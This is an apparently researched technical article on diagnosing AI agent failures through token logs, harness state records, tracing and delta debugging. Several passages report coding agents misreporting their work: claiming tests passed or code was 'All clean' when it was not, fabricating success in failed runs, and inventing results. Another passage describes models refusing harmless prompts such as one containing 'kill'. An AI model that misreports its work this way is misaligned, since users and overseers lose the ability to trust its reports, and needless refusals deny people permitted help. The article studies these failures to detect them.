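NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Tool Calls*, written for the company's Dynamo serving framework, recommends adding `"logprobs": true` to the request. The response then lists every generated token with its exact bytes, and joining the bytes gives the model's output before parsing. In this example, the output is `{"path": "notes.md", "text": "Close it with } and save."}` followed by the marker that ends the call. The sampled tokens are well formed, so the parser is at fault. It evidently stopped at the first closing brace, which was inside a string. To confirm this, the investigator can run the saved text through the parser alone and check that it cuts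 the text at the same place.

Now suppose that the transcript is identical but the bytes also end at the brace, so the parser passed on what it received. The next thing to check is the stop reason. If it is "length", the output hit the token limit, which the harness or its user set. If the model stopped normally, it produced an end-of-turn token in the middle of a string, and either the model or the sampling code is responsible.

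*STEMGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate electron microscopes, reports both kinds of failure. GPT-5 mini used much of its 1,024-token limit on reasoning and ran out partway through its JSON. Other outputs were complete but looked truncated because the parser had misread them. The researchers fixed the parser and reran 30 combinations of task and settings, but the failure rate stayed near 100% because most outputs were empty or cut off.

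Raw logs can also leave the cause of a failure unclear. gpt-oss is OpenAI's family of open-weight models, and its output format, Harmony, puts reasoning, tool calls and answers in one stream, separated by control tokens. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) solved 42% of a coding benchmark with the larger gpt-oss model, compared with a published 62%. Their logs contained calls with empty arguments and tool names that included pieces of control tokens. The model could plausibly have caused these errors, because OpenAI recommends running it at temperature 1, where it may break the format by itself. However, *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) reports that this is rare if the harness uses Harmony properly and offers familiar tools.

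Gupta and colleagues turned to the serving stack after seeing the share of input read from the prompt cache fall to zero in the middle of some sessions. This meant that the conversation the harness sent back no longer matched the one the server had stored, and the two could differ only in the last assistant message. The team traced the corruption to the code that splits the Harmony stream into separate fields, and after a fix the score rose to 64.64%. The model may have contributed, since the splitting code failed on badly formed boundaries in the stream and the problem appeared at high temperatures. But the server returned the damaged calls as normal ones, and the model then used further steps to repair mistakes it hadn't made in that form.

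### What an unlikely token proves

The output that ended in the middle of a string may have come from a sampling fault. The logged tokens would suggest this if the end-of-turn token had a log-probability of −11.5, or about 1 in 100,000, while the model gave 97% to the word "and". Anthropic's compiler bug, which sometimes dropped the most probable token, could have produced this pattern.

A single very unlikely token is weak evidence, because a long session can easily contain one by chance. If very unlikely tokens have a combined probability of 0.01% at each position, a session of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9999^10,000). Investigators also mostly read failed sessions, where such tokens may be more common because sampling one can cause a failure. Several unlikely tokens close together, or the same oddity in many sessions, would be stronger evidence.

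The sampling settings can make the test much stricter. At temperature zero, any token other than the top one points to an error. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.95, "and" would be the only candidate in the example, so a correct sampler could not have ended the turn there. The log also has to record whether the server calculated log-probabilities before or after it applied temperature and constraints, because a token forced by a constraint can have a probability near 0 before the constraint is applied and 1 afterward.

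If the model assigned a wrong token a probability of 99%, the sampling code did not cause the error, but another part of the serving stack may have. A damaged prompt, the wrong weights or low-precision arithmetic would distort the probabilities before sampling. The best check is to score the same tokens on a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders can do only when the weights are public.

### Forced tokens

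Constrained decoding, the mechanism behind the Codex answers that changed language, can force unlikely text even when it works correctly. If the model puts 99.9% of its probability on tokens that the required format rules out, the decoder has to pick from the other 0.1%, and the model has to continue from there. vLLM's *Tool Calling* also guarantees only a call that a parser can read, "not a high-quality one".

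Any constraint on the model's output also has to match the format the parser expects. In a proposed code change, vLLM developers explain that the server could force Kimi to use a generic JSON format when a request required a tool call. Kimi's own format uses different markers, so its parser might not recognize the constrained output.

Blocking invalid tool calls can hide a model's tendency to make them. Wang and Sang gave Llama-3.1-8B programming problems and a tool for running tests. On 22 of 100 problems, the model tried to call the function it was supposed to write instead of the testing tool. Turning on strict mode, which blocks calls to tools that don't exist, reduced this to zero and raised the number of solved problems from 44 to 61. A similar difference explains part of the gap between Moonshot's API and vLLM. After the template fixes, Kimi K2 on vLLM made about 1,000 valid calls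 (the engineer gives both 971 and 1,007), but more than 300 others failed validation, some of them because they named tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's API blocks such calls during decoding. The log should include this server setting because whether the model seems to invent tools depends on it.

### Why saved text cannot replace token IDs

Saving only the text and converting it back into tokens later doesn't reliably recover what the model produced, because different token sequences can decode to the same text. In an example from LMSYS, a model generates "Hel" and "lo", but a tokenizer given "Hello" returns a single token. With tool calls, the text itself also changes. The model writes compact JSON, the server parses it into an object, and the template prints the object into the next prompt with a space after each comma and colon.

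Re-encoding a transcript preserves its meaning but can produce different tokens from the ones the model generated, so log-probabilities calculated from the re-encoded text can be for the wrong sequence. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where the trainer would be adjusting the model on the wrong tokens. Much of the tooling for recording exact tokens was developed for reinforcement learning.

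LMSYS built a comparison tool for training that would also suit investigators. It compares the tokens saved during a session with the tokens produced by rendering the whole conversation again. It first checks that the special markers appear in the same order, then decodes the tokens between them and compares the text, so identical text that was split into different tokens passes. Differences in the assistant's own text are common, so the tool logs them as non-critical. A difference in the markers, a user message or a tool result indicates a real bug, because those parts involve no randomness.

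### What servers return, and what to save with it

Anyone who runs an open model can obtain all of these records. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM's `return_token_ids` option has returned both the rendered prompt and the sampled output as token IDs. Some agent frameworks already collect these IDs, including Strands Agents through an add-on. According to NVIDIA, Dynamo's log-probability option works only for responses that aren't streamed, and it omits the reasoning for several model families, including gpt-oss's Harmony format. Dynamo rejects the option by default when running on the SGLang engine, because collecting the data slows the server.

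Hosted APIs return limited token data. OpenAI's gives token counts and log-probabilities but no token IDs, according to Microsoft's documentation for Agent Lightning, a training framework. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tested the endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, and only for the top 5 to 20 candidate tokens.

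The records are hard to interpret without some metadata. The model version should include the tokenizer and template revisions, since Moonshot fixed Kimi K2's prompts without changing the weights. The sampling parameters should be the ones the server applied, which may differ from the ones the harness requested. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong decoding settings caused a significant share of the odd benchmark scores that users reported, and the company's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model is reasoning. The stop reason shows whether the output was truncated or ended normally. A request ID lets the provider find its own records of the call, including the serving cluster and hardware, which customers normally can't see. The number of cached tokens is easy to save and, as with gpt-oss, can show that the history changed.

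### Testing an endpoint from outside

Customers of a closed model can't get the rendered tokens, the full reasoning or information about which hardware ran the model. But they can save every raw request and response, and they can test the endpoint. Running a fixed set of prompts every day, starting before anything goes wrong, gives them a baseline. The set should include long sessions with tool calls, because short prompts miss some faults. Moonshot AI uses a mathematics test with very long outputs to catch cache bugs and losses from quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money.

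A customer can compare providers of the same model by sending them all the same requests. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* did this with 4,000 requests, measuring how often a provider's model called a tool when Moonshot's did and how many of the calls fit the required schema. In the November 2025 results, every call from Groq fit the schema, but its agreement with Moonshot on when to call a tool was 69.5%, below the 80% that Moonshot considered acceptable. Together's agreement was acceptable, but only 72% of its calls fit the schema. The two problems probably need different repairs, since Moonshot treats agreement as a check on how the provider deployed the model and the schema score as a check on the provider's engineering. Repeated runs on Moonshot's own API agreed only about 84% of the time, so a single differing answer is weak evidence of a fault.

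Statistical tests can check whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models with the published weights and found that 11 differed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large distances between copies of the same model on different serving software, so a difference does not prove cheating or even a fault. It also found that the test seldom detected quantization in smaller models.

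Cheaper methods test one endpoint repeatedly to detect changes over time. The log-probability study sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and tracked the probabilities of the reply's first token. In a little over four months, it flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. In one case the decoded tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests that the tokenizer changed rather than the model. The method usually can't distinguish a model change from an infrastructure change, and none of the providers the researchers contacted would give details.

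*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without log-probabilities. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the answer. At temperature zero the endpoint alternates between the two, and even a tiny change in the model breaks the tie, so one token stops appearing. Over 23 days the method flagged 8 of 53 endpoints. Together's public changelog confirmed that one of these had changed because the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. The method fails when the host hides the model's reasoning, as Amazon Bedrock did for gpt-oss, because the first generated token is then not visible.

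A provider that swaps in a cheaper model for only some requests is harder to catch, because honest providers also differ in temperature, penalties and system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, handles this by scoring each answer on a local copy of the advertised model:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here s is the surprisal of each token (its log-probability with the sign reversed), H is the model's average surprisal at that point, and σ² is the variance of that surprisal. An answer that the advertised model could easily have written scores near zero. The method picks the temperature that brings the batch's scores closest to zero, which accounts for most legitimate differences in settings, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the endpoint if the count is higher than legitimate configurations produce.

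When a tenth of 200 requests went to another model, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It raised false alarms on at most 6.9% of audits for any of 26 honest endpoints. A version of Gao's test, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, detected no substitutions on the short answers used to compare the two. API-TAIL is weakest when the substitute is closely related to the advertised model, and it detected no substitutions in one setting where the substitute was that model's previous release.

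This test would not have helped with Claude's routing error in August 2025, because it requires access to the model's weights. The error would have been hard to detect with other tests too. In the first weeks, a batch of 200 independent requests would have contained only one or two misrouted ones, and with sticky routing a tester might have found none.

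## Which state of the harness and the environment has to be saved?

A raw request shows what the harness sent, but often not why. If a user's instruction is missing from the request, compaction may have dropped it, or a second process may have overwritten the saved history. To find out which, an investigator needs the harness's state at that step and the state of the files and services the agent was working on.

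### Settings, permissions and memory

The harness has to save the configuration values it actually used, after every override. The first version of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, had more than 140 configuration fields, and the command line, web page and GitHub app each changed them in their own way. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that two runs with identical parameters could still diverge. A saved configuration file would not have explained the difference.

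| Record | What to save | A failure it helps explain |
|---|---|---|
| Harness build | Exact commit, and whether the build is public or internal | Staff can't reproduce a customer's bug |
| System prompt | Version and assembled text | Answers get worse after an edit to the prompt |
| Feature flags and settings | Final values, after every override | Two customers on the same version get different behavior |
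| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions and schemas in the order sent, and again after each change | The model calls a tool that has disappeared |
| Permissions | Rules in force, each decision, who made it, and how often the agent used it | A command runs without the user's consent |
| Memory and rules files | Text that entered the prompt, its source, and every write | The agent follows an instruction that nobody gave in this session |
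| Retries and timeouts | Every attempt, its time limit and how it ended | The agent sends the same email twice |
| Sub-agents | The parent's step, the task handed over, the sub-agent's full log and its result | The main agent repeats a sub-agent's mistake |
| Compactions | Full input and output, plus the summarizer's model and prompt | The agent forgets a constraint |
| Tool calls | Arguments, full result, exit code, error stream and file changes | The agent reports a success that never happened |

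Several parts of this state change during a run, so saving one copy at the start isn't enough. Many agents reach outside tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and Bolin notes that such a server can change its list of tools mid-conversation. The saved permission rules also need to list the tools they cover. Codex's sandbox applies only to its own shell tool, so a log entry reading "sandbox on" would be true but misleading about a command that an MCP tool ran.

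Permission decisions are easy to leave out of a log. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of existing agent logs that rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The paper also describes agents that carry out one approved action several times, because a retry or a restart after a crash issues a new authorization from the same approval. Only a count of how many times each approval has been used, kept outside the prompt, would show this.

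Text can also enter the prompt without appearing in the tool log. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a 2026 comparison of four coding agents, gave them a file of project rules. Claude Code put the file in the context without a tool call, then opened it again with a tool call in 23 of 60 steps under one condition and 49 of 60 under another. Anyone counting only the tool calls would wrongly conclude that the model often worked without the rules. By contrast, the study's parser for Codex transcripts marked the file as read in every step, including 36 steps where no such file existed. If the harness saves a copy of the rules text as it builds each prompt, nobody has to infer from tool calls whether the model had the rules.

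Some designs leave out records that a reader could work out later. *ESAA* (2026), a logging scheme for software agents, defines separate events for starting an attempt, timing out and rejecting an output. One of its case studies reduces 15 event types to 5, on the grounds that internal events such as file writes can be inferred when an agent has claimed a task and completed it. That is reasonable when everything works, but after a failed run the investigator may be trying to find out whether the file write happened at all.

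When the harness compacts context, it should save both the full input and the summary. Anthropic points out that compacted messages can be recovered only if someone stored them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark in which compaction methods kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints that users had set. A script can then check whether file names and identifiers from the input are still in the summary. Checking a paraphrased constraint usually takes another model call, which should also be logged.

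Shah and Kathrotia tested how much these records help. They planted faults in 120 runs, such as a dropped constraint or a reused approval, and traced each one backward through the log. They found the exact step in 16.7% of the runs with a log of tool calls alone, and in 98.3% with the full records. Without the links that show where each piece of content came from, the 98.3% fell to 48.3%. The records were designed to catch the kinds of faults that were planted, so the figure for real failures would probably be much lower than 98.3%. The low score for tool logs is easier to believe, because a tool log has no entry for a compaction or a memory write.

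### What to keep from a tool call

Harnesses often shorten long tool results before adding them to the prompt. Suppose a test run prints 5,000 lines, the harness keeps the first and last hundred, and the only failure is on line 2,600. An investigator needs the full result to see that a test failed, and the shortened one to see that the failure was missing from the model's prompt. With only the shortened version, the investigator would conclude, as the model did, that the tests passed.

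The log needs each command's exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, with 0 normally meaning success. It also needs the error stream, a separate channel for warnings and diagnostics. Both matter most when the main output is empty or looks fine. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a code checker called Biome but kept only the output lines containing "Checked". That left one line, which gave the number of files checked, and the agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. The exit code might not have helped here, because a shell normally returns the code of the last command in a chain, which may be the filter. The log therefore needs the exact command as well.

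Outside services can fail without returning an error. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested commercial APIs as agent tools, and 94 of its 192 full runs ended on a response with zero rows. In some, the model had searched for a category the API didn't recognize, such as "information security", and the API returned nothing instead of rejecting the term. Models retried with a different value in 11 of those runs, and none recovered a result. *SilentProbe* reports that 12% of silent failures led to an invented figure in the answer. In those cases, the saved arguments and empty result would show that the problem started with the API, although the model still invented the figure.

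The harness should compare the workspace before and after each call to a tool that changes files, because the tool's own report may be wrong. In one test in *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the delivered agent reported that a change to the workspace had been applied exactly once. The test environment had recorded no such change, and the file was still missing from the local file list. The comparison should also include files that version control ignores. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes a checkpoint system that covers these files and ties each saved copy to a position in the task history, so an investigator can match a change to the step that made it.

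### Comparing the agent's account with the tool log

Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from real coding sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Entirely invented actions seem to be a small part of the problem. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users objected, 235 overstated what the agent's work had achieved, and only 13 were wrong about whether or when an action happened, or what it changed. This sample probably undercounts invented actions, because it is harder for a user to notice that a command never ran than that an app still crashes.

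Claims about actions the agent never took are the easiest false claims to catch with a log. One agent listed a button among "7 locations updated" when it had only added an import to the button's file. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) automates a simple version of this check by counting runs where the final message says tests passed but the command log contains no test run. Overstated success takes more reading to catch. Yang and colleagues describe a plugin that passed a startup test in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung. The test had really run, but the log showed that it used a mock client instead of the actual services.

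*Failure as a Process* (2026) found that command-line agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, starting at about the point where the run could no longer recover.

A missing entry in the tool log doesn't always mean that the model never requested the action. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026), 13 models answered questions using simulated tools, and they reported tool results when no tool had run in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Such a report isn't necessarily simple dishonesty by the model. Gurram examined 469 runs by proprietary models with no executed call, and in 462 of them the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same output. The harness's parser gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without executing the call.

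Both the model and the harness contributed to the failure. The model made up a result before it had one, and the harness let it keep writing and then discarded the call. Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models, issued tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with its native calling format. Gurram therefore treats the rates as properties of each model as run in this harness.

### Full snapshots or a log of changes

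A harness can save a full copy of its state at every step, which lets an investigator open any step directly, without special software. Alternatively, the harness can keep an append-only event log, adding one record for each change and never editing an old one. To recover the state at step 50, a program applies every change from the beginning up to that step.

Copying everything gets expensive because each request contains the whole conversation so far. If the context grows by 2,000 tokens a turn for 200 turns, storing every request whole takes

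$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 200) = 2{,}000 \times \frac{200 \times 201}{2} = 40{,}200{,}000 \text{ tokens.}$$

Storing only the additions takes 2,000 × 200 = 400,000 tokens, about a hundredth as much as storing the full prompt for every call. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 1.6 megabytes instead of 160. A fixed opening with 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions would widen the gap, adding 4 million tokens to the total for full prompts and 20,000 to the total for additions. Compaction would narrow the gap, because a harness with a 200,000-token window would compact about halfway through, reducing the total for full prompts to around 20 million tokens.

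Event logs are small and quick to replay in practice. Wang and colleagues measured 433 coding sessions in the redesigned OpenHands, which uses an event log. The median session took up 380 kilobytes and the largest 3.4 megabytes. Rebuilding the state from the log took 4 milliseconds in the median case and 19 milliseconds for the longest session.

The rebuilt request may differ slightly from the one the harness sent. A hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, can detect this. The harness hashes each full request just before sending it and saves the result, usually 32 bytes. The investigator rebuilds the request from the log and hashes it again. If the hashes match, the reconstruction is exact for all practical purposes. If they don't, either the log is missing something or the rebuilding code differs from the code that built the original, which is another reason to save the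 harness build. Hashing each message separately as well shows where the difference begins.

Small things can break the match. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an agent framework that computes all of its state from an event log. Its components may not read the clock directly, because a later rebuild would get a different time, so they use the timestamp saved in the log. The hashes will also never match if the harness redacts a password in the log but not in the request. The harness can avoid this by masking the password before adding the tool result to either one.

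A matching hash covers only what the harness sent. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agents that abandoned some steps and went back to an earlier point. The server kept its stored computation for the abandoned steps, and this changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request did not contain the abandoned text. The log should therefore record every rewind and keep the abandoned steps. *L3M* (2026), another log-based agent design, does this and also logs permission grants and budget changes.

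The environment can't be rebuilt from the log in the same way. Files and databases exist outside the harness, other programs may change them, and running the same command twice can give different results. *LogAct* (2026) concludes that replaying the log from the beginning on a new machine, as some database systems do, is infeasible for agents. The workspace needs snapshots, preferably of running programs as well as files. These can also need few resources, because little changes between steps. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves only the changes to files and memory, and takes milliseconds per checkpoint. For an outside website or payment service, a snapshot is usually impossible, and the best available record is the exact response.

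A sensible combination is an event log for the harness, snapshots for the workspace and saved responses for everything else. Each snapshot should include the number of the log entry it belongs to.

### When errors turn into plausible prose

All these records depend on errors reaching the log in a recognizable form. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied cases where they didn't, in a personal assistant that Wu had built and ran on a single Mac. The assistant connects language models to WhatsApp and Discord and has about 40 scheduled jobs, such as a nightly digest of the user's notes. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator stayed green, although the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. For each incident, Wu traced what triggered the failure, what spread it and what hid it.

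| Class of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the operating system | 1 | A safety wrapper failed because macOS lacks a command that Linux has |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A parser read the model's output by line number, so one missing line shifted every field |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | An alert gave an error code but not the cause |
| Fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into an industry analysis |
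| Skipped steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody added it to the schedule |

Some errors disappeared. An audit counted only checks with the status "fail", but checks that crashed had the status "error", so it reported that everything was in order. Other errors reached the user without their cause. The digest once failed because a backup provider's free quota had run out. The provider's response gave this reason, but one layer wrapped it in a general "502" error, the next didn't read the details, and the user received only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". If each layer had saved the response it received, the cause would have been obvious.

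In one incident, a malformed character in some scraped text cut off a request, and the server returned an error. The script wrote that error to its normal output instead of the error stream. The next program treated normal output as data, so it saved the error messages as findings from the user's notes. A model told to look for common themes in these findings wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the assistant sent to the user as a routine digest. Anyone reading the digest would have blamed the model for hallucinating, but the saved input would have led them to the script. Wu added several protections, the most important of which sent the script's diagnostics to the error stream.

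Wu overstates the case in arguing that in all four fabrication incidents the model behaved as trained and the system had given it polluted context. In one of them, the model call had failed, and a fallback script filled a weekly review with leftover headings. The script also wrote `"llm": true` in the status file regardless of what had happened, so the harness's own record was false. In another, the model received a true list of research papers and inferred that the user's project must have released a new version. Either a clearer label on the list or a more careful model might have prevented that.

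People noticed about 70% of the silent failures by reading what the assistant sent them. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, but that the checks added afterward would at least partly block 13 from recurring. These figures come from one system with an unusually attentive owner. Wu and Claude, which helped build the system and write the paper, classified the incidents without independent reviewers. The figures also exclude failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study, so some failures may have gone unnoticed for longer than the 13 hours to 60 days that Wu reports.

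In the 60-day failure, macOS blocked a backup from writing to an external drive. Wu tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks. During that time, macOS was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the system recorded as normal. The tools now save the error stream separately and label a blocked check as blocked.

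## Which debugging methods for distributed systems carry over to agents?

An agent's logs usually come from several computers. The harness may run on a laptop, the model on a provider's servers, the tools on other companies' machines and the sub-agents in the cloud. Engineers have debugged services spread over many machines for decades, and most of their methods work on agents to some extent. These methods are better for tracing where information went than for showing that an answer was wrong.

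### Ordering events when clocks disagree

Suppose one log shows a sub-agent deleting a configuration file at 10:00:03, and another shows a test failing at 10:00:01 because that file was missing. Either something else removed the file first or the two computers' clocks are out of sync. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) showed how to order events without trusting the clocks. One event "happened before" another if it came earlier in the same process, or if the first sent a message and the second received it. The relation also holds between events connected by a chain of such links. If no chain connects two events, they are concurrent, and neither can have affected the other.

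A program can track this order with counters called logical clocks. Each process raises its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message it sends. The receiver then moves its own counter past that value. An effect therefore always has a higher number than its cause, but a higher number doesn't prove that one event followed from another, because concurrent events can also have different numbers.

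If the main agent started the test only after receiving the sub-agent's report on the deletion, then the deletion came first, regardless of the timestamps. If the test and the sub-agent ran in parallel, the messages don't show whether the deletion came first. Lamport describes a similar gap: a person enters a request on one computer, then phones a friend, who enters another request on a different computer. The system may put the friend's request first because it has no record of the call. Sub-agents that share a workspace can likewise influence each other through files. The log needs to record every read and write, with the file's version number, so that an investigator can treat a write and a later read of that version as a message sent and received.

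Within a single session, Lamport's order rules out few earlier steps as the cause of a failure. The prompt at step 50 normally contains all 49 earlier steps, so any of them could have influenced that step. *FALAT* (2026) narrows the search by linking steps that depend on one another and labeling the links, to separate the step where an error began from the steps that passed it on. Identifying these links requires interpreting each step, so they are less certain than an order based on recorded messages.

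### Passing a trace ID to a sub-agent

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google follows a request through its services. A single web search could involve thousands of machines. Dapper records each operation as a span, with a start time, an end time, its own ID and the ID of the parent span that caused it. All the spans from one request share a trace ID and form a tree, called a trace. Google put the code that passes these IDs along into a few common libraries, so most programmers didn't have to think about it. The tree also limits clock errors, because a server can't receive a request before the client sends it.

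Agents can pass the IDs through their tool servers. Model Context Protocol (2026) standardized the field names for this in its July release candidate. The main field, `traceparent`, holds the trace ID, the calling span's ID and a flag for whether to keep the trace. It goes in the tool call's `_meta` section, separate from the tool's arguments.

Suppose a user asks for a sales report, and the main agent calls a research tool that starts a sub-agent on another machine. The finished report wrongly states that there were no sales in March.

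| Span | Parent | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | The main agent handles the user's request |
| B | A | The model asks for the research tool |
| C | A | The tool server receives the call and starts a sub-agent |
| D | C | The sub-agent works on the question |
| E | D | The sales database returns zero rows for "Mar" |

The main agent's log contains only the sub-agent's summary. An investigator can use the shared trace ID to find span E and see that the database probably needed "March" or "03".

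The chain breaks if any program drops or renames the field. Cole, who proposed the same convention for connections between clients and agents, gives the example of one side using `traceparent` and the other `otel.traceparent`. The sub-agent would then start a new trace, and both halves would look complete. Software support is also uneven. According to Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*, the framework adds the IDs to outgoing tool calls, but its server-side code covers only tool servers in the same process. An outside company may not share its spans, although the ID would still help the company find them.

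When a program combines several requests into one operation, Dapper attributes the work to only one of their traces. Model servers batch requests all the time, so to investigate a bug like the one in Claude's sampling code, the provider would need a record of every request in the batch.

### Which traces to keep

Tracing every request slowed Google's web search by 16%, so the first production version of Dapper, Google's tracing system, kept one trace in 1,024. It selected traces at the start of each request, a method called head sampling. This suits a busy search engine, but in an agent it discards the traces of most rare failures.

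Suppose a service handles 100,000 agent runs a day and a fault ruins 1 run in 10,000, or ten a day. If the service keeps 1% of runs at random, it saves one failed run every ten days on average. The chance of saving at least one on a given day is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

With Dapper's sampling, the agent service in this example, which starts about one run a second, would take about 200 days to collect 20 failed runs to compare. A search engine with 10,000 requests a second and the same failure rate would have 86,400 failures a day, and the sampling would save about 84 of them. Sigelman and colleagues wrote that services with only dozens of requests a second can trace them all.

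Storage isn't much of an obstacle either. The median OpenHands session is 380 kilobytes, so 100,000 runs a day at that size would take up 38 gigabytes. Google was already generating more than a terabyte of sampled traces a day in 2010.

Tail sampling waits until a run ends and then keeps the failures and a few successes. It works well for crashes and timeouts, but an agent that issues a wrong refund may finish normally, and the customer may not complain for a week. It is safer to store every run for a few weeks, then keep those with complaints, corrections or failed checks, plus a random share of the rest. The random share gives investigators normal runs for comparison and may include failures that nobody noticed.

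### Cutting a context down to the passage that matters

Delta debugging automatically removes the irrelevant parts of an input that makes a program fail. The algorithm in Zeller and Hildebrandt's *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002) first splits the input in two and tests each half. If one half still causes the failure, the algorithm discards the other and repeats. If neither does, it cuts the input into smaller pieces and tests each piece alone, then the input with each piece removed in turn. It stops when removing any single remaining element makes the failure disappear. In a draft of the paper, Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, the method took 139 tests to reduce 95 user actions that crashed the Mozilla browser to 3, and 896 lines of a web page to one.

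*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) applies the method to harmless prompts that models refuse. One model refused to answer "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", and the algorithm reduced the prompt to the word "kill". The model answered when "terminate" replaced "kill". Rewriting only the triggers in this way cut refusals on two benchmarks by 69% on average. *SkillReducer* (2026) uses the same algorithm to shorten descriptions of an agent's skills, keeping only the clauses the agent needs to choose the right skill.

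The same search works on a long agent session. Suppose an agent with 64 messages in its context commits code without running the tests, because an old web page among those messages describes the tests as broken. A developer with the saved request can send shortened versions of it and check only the model's next action. If the page always caused the failure, six rounds of halving would find it in at most 12 trials.

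But one prompt can produce different outputs. Say the agent skips the tests 60% of the time with the page in its context and 5% of the time without it. If the developer runs each version once, the chance that all six halves containing the page fail is 0.6^6, or under 5%. If the developer instead runs each version ten times and counts it as failing when at least three runs fail, each verdict has about a 1.2% chance of being wrong. The search then takes up to 120 model calls and has about an 87% chance of getting all 12 verdicts right. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to zero during the search, which reduces the variation but may not match the agent's settings when it failed.

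Removing messages can also create new problems. Many APIs reject a tool result without its matching call, so the developer has to remove the two together. A shorter prompt can make a failure disappear by reducing context rot, even if no single passage caused it. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), an agent had to list every product that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no matches and stopped, a kind of mistake that became more common as the context grew. Replacing the deleted text with harmless text of the same length would help show whether the failure came from what the text said or from the length of the prompt.

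Deleting text also can't reveal that something was missing. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes agents that asked a reasonable question, received the answer and asked again. This happened in 45–67% of episodes across three models. The harness had left the agent's own question out of the next prompt, and when the researchers put it back, the repetition stopped on both models they tested. A second version of Zeller's algorithm could find a fault like this, because it narrows the difference between a working input and a failing one.

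The researchers later edited one model's weights, and it began asking again even with its earlier question in the prompt. The same symptom therefore came from the harness in one case and from the model in the other. Zhou and colleagues similarly warn that the fragment their search finds is enough to trigger a refusal but may not be its only cause.

### Comparing failing runs with successful ones

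Statistical debugging looks for parts of a program that run more often when it fails. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to groups of agents by running each failed task another 20 times. A language model turned the logs into lists of actions and grouped actions that meant the same thing. In one task, agents had to find a number in a university paper about feeding a dragon. Failed runs often contained the same badly worded web search, while successful runs usually used a better one.

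A common score for this is the Ochiai formula:

$$S = \frac{n_{cf}}{\sqrt{(n_{cf}+n_{uf})(n_{cf}+n_{cs})}}$$

Here $n_{cf}$ is the number of failed runs that contain the action, $n_{uf}$ the number of failed runs without it, and $n_{cs}$ the number of successful runs that contain it. Suppose 12 of 20 runs fail, and the bad search appears in 9 of the failures and 1 of the successes. Its score is 9/√(12 × 10), or 0.82. Opening a browser, which happens in all 20 runs, scores 12/√(12 × 20), or 0.77. Counting only the failed runs that contain each action would have ranked opening the browser higher. The formula ranks the bad search higher, but only by a small margin.

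Ge and colleagues added adjustments for repeated actions and for how active each agent was. Their method picked the right step in 29% of 184 failed runs, compared with 14% for random guessing, and took an average of 105 minutes per failure. Although random variation makes delta debugging harder, this method depends on it, because a task that fails every time provides no successful runs to compare with the failed ones.

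The method works less well on agents that correct themselves. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that a successful run may contain an error that the agent later repaired, which makes the error look less suspicious. An action can also be common in failed runs because agents take it in response to a problem, as when an agent makes a new plan after a bad search.

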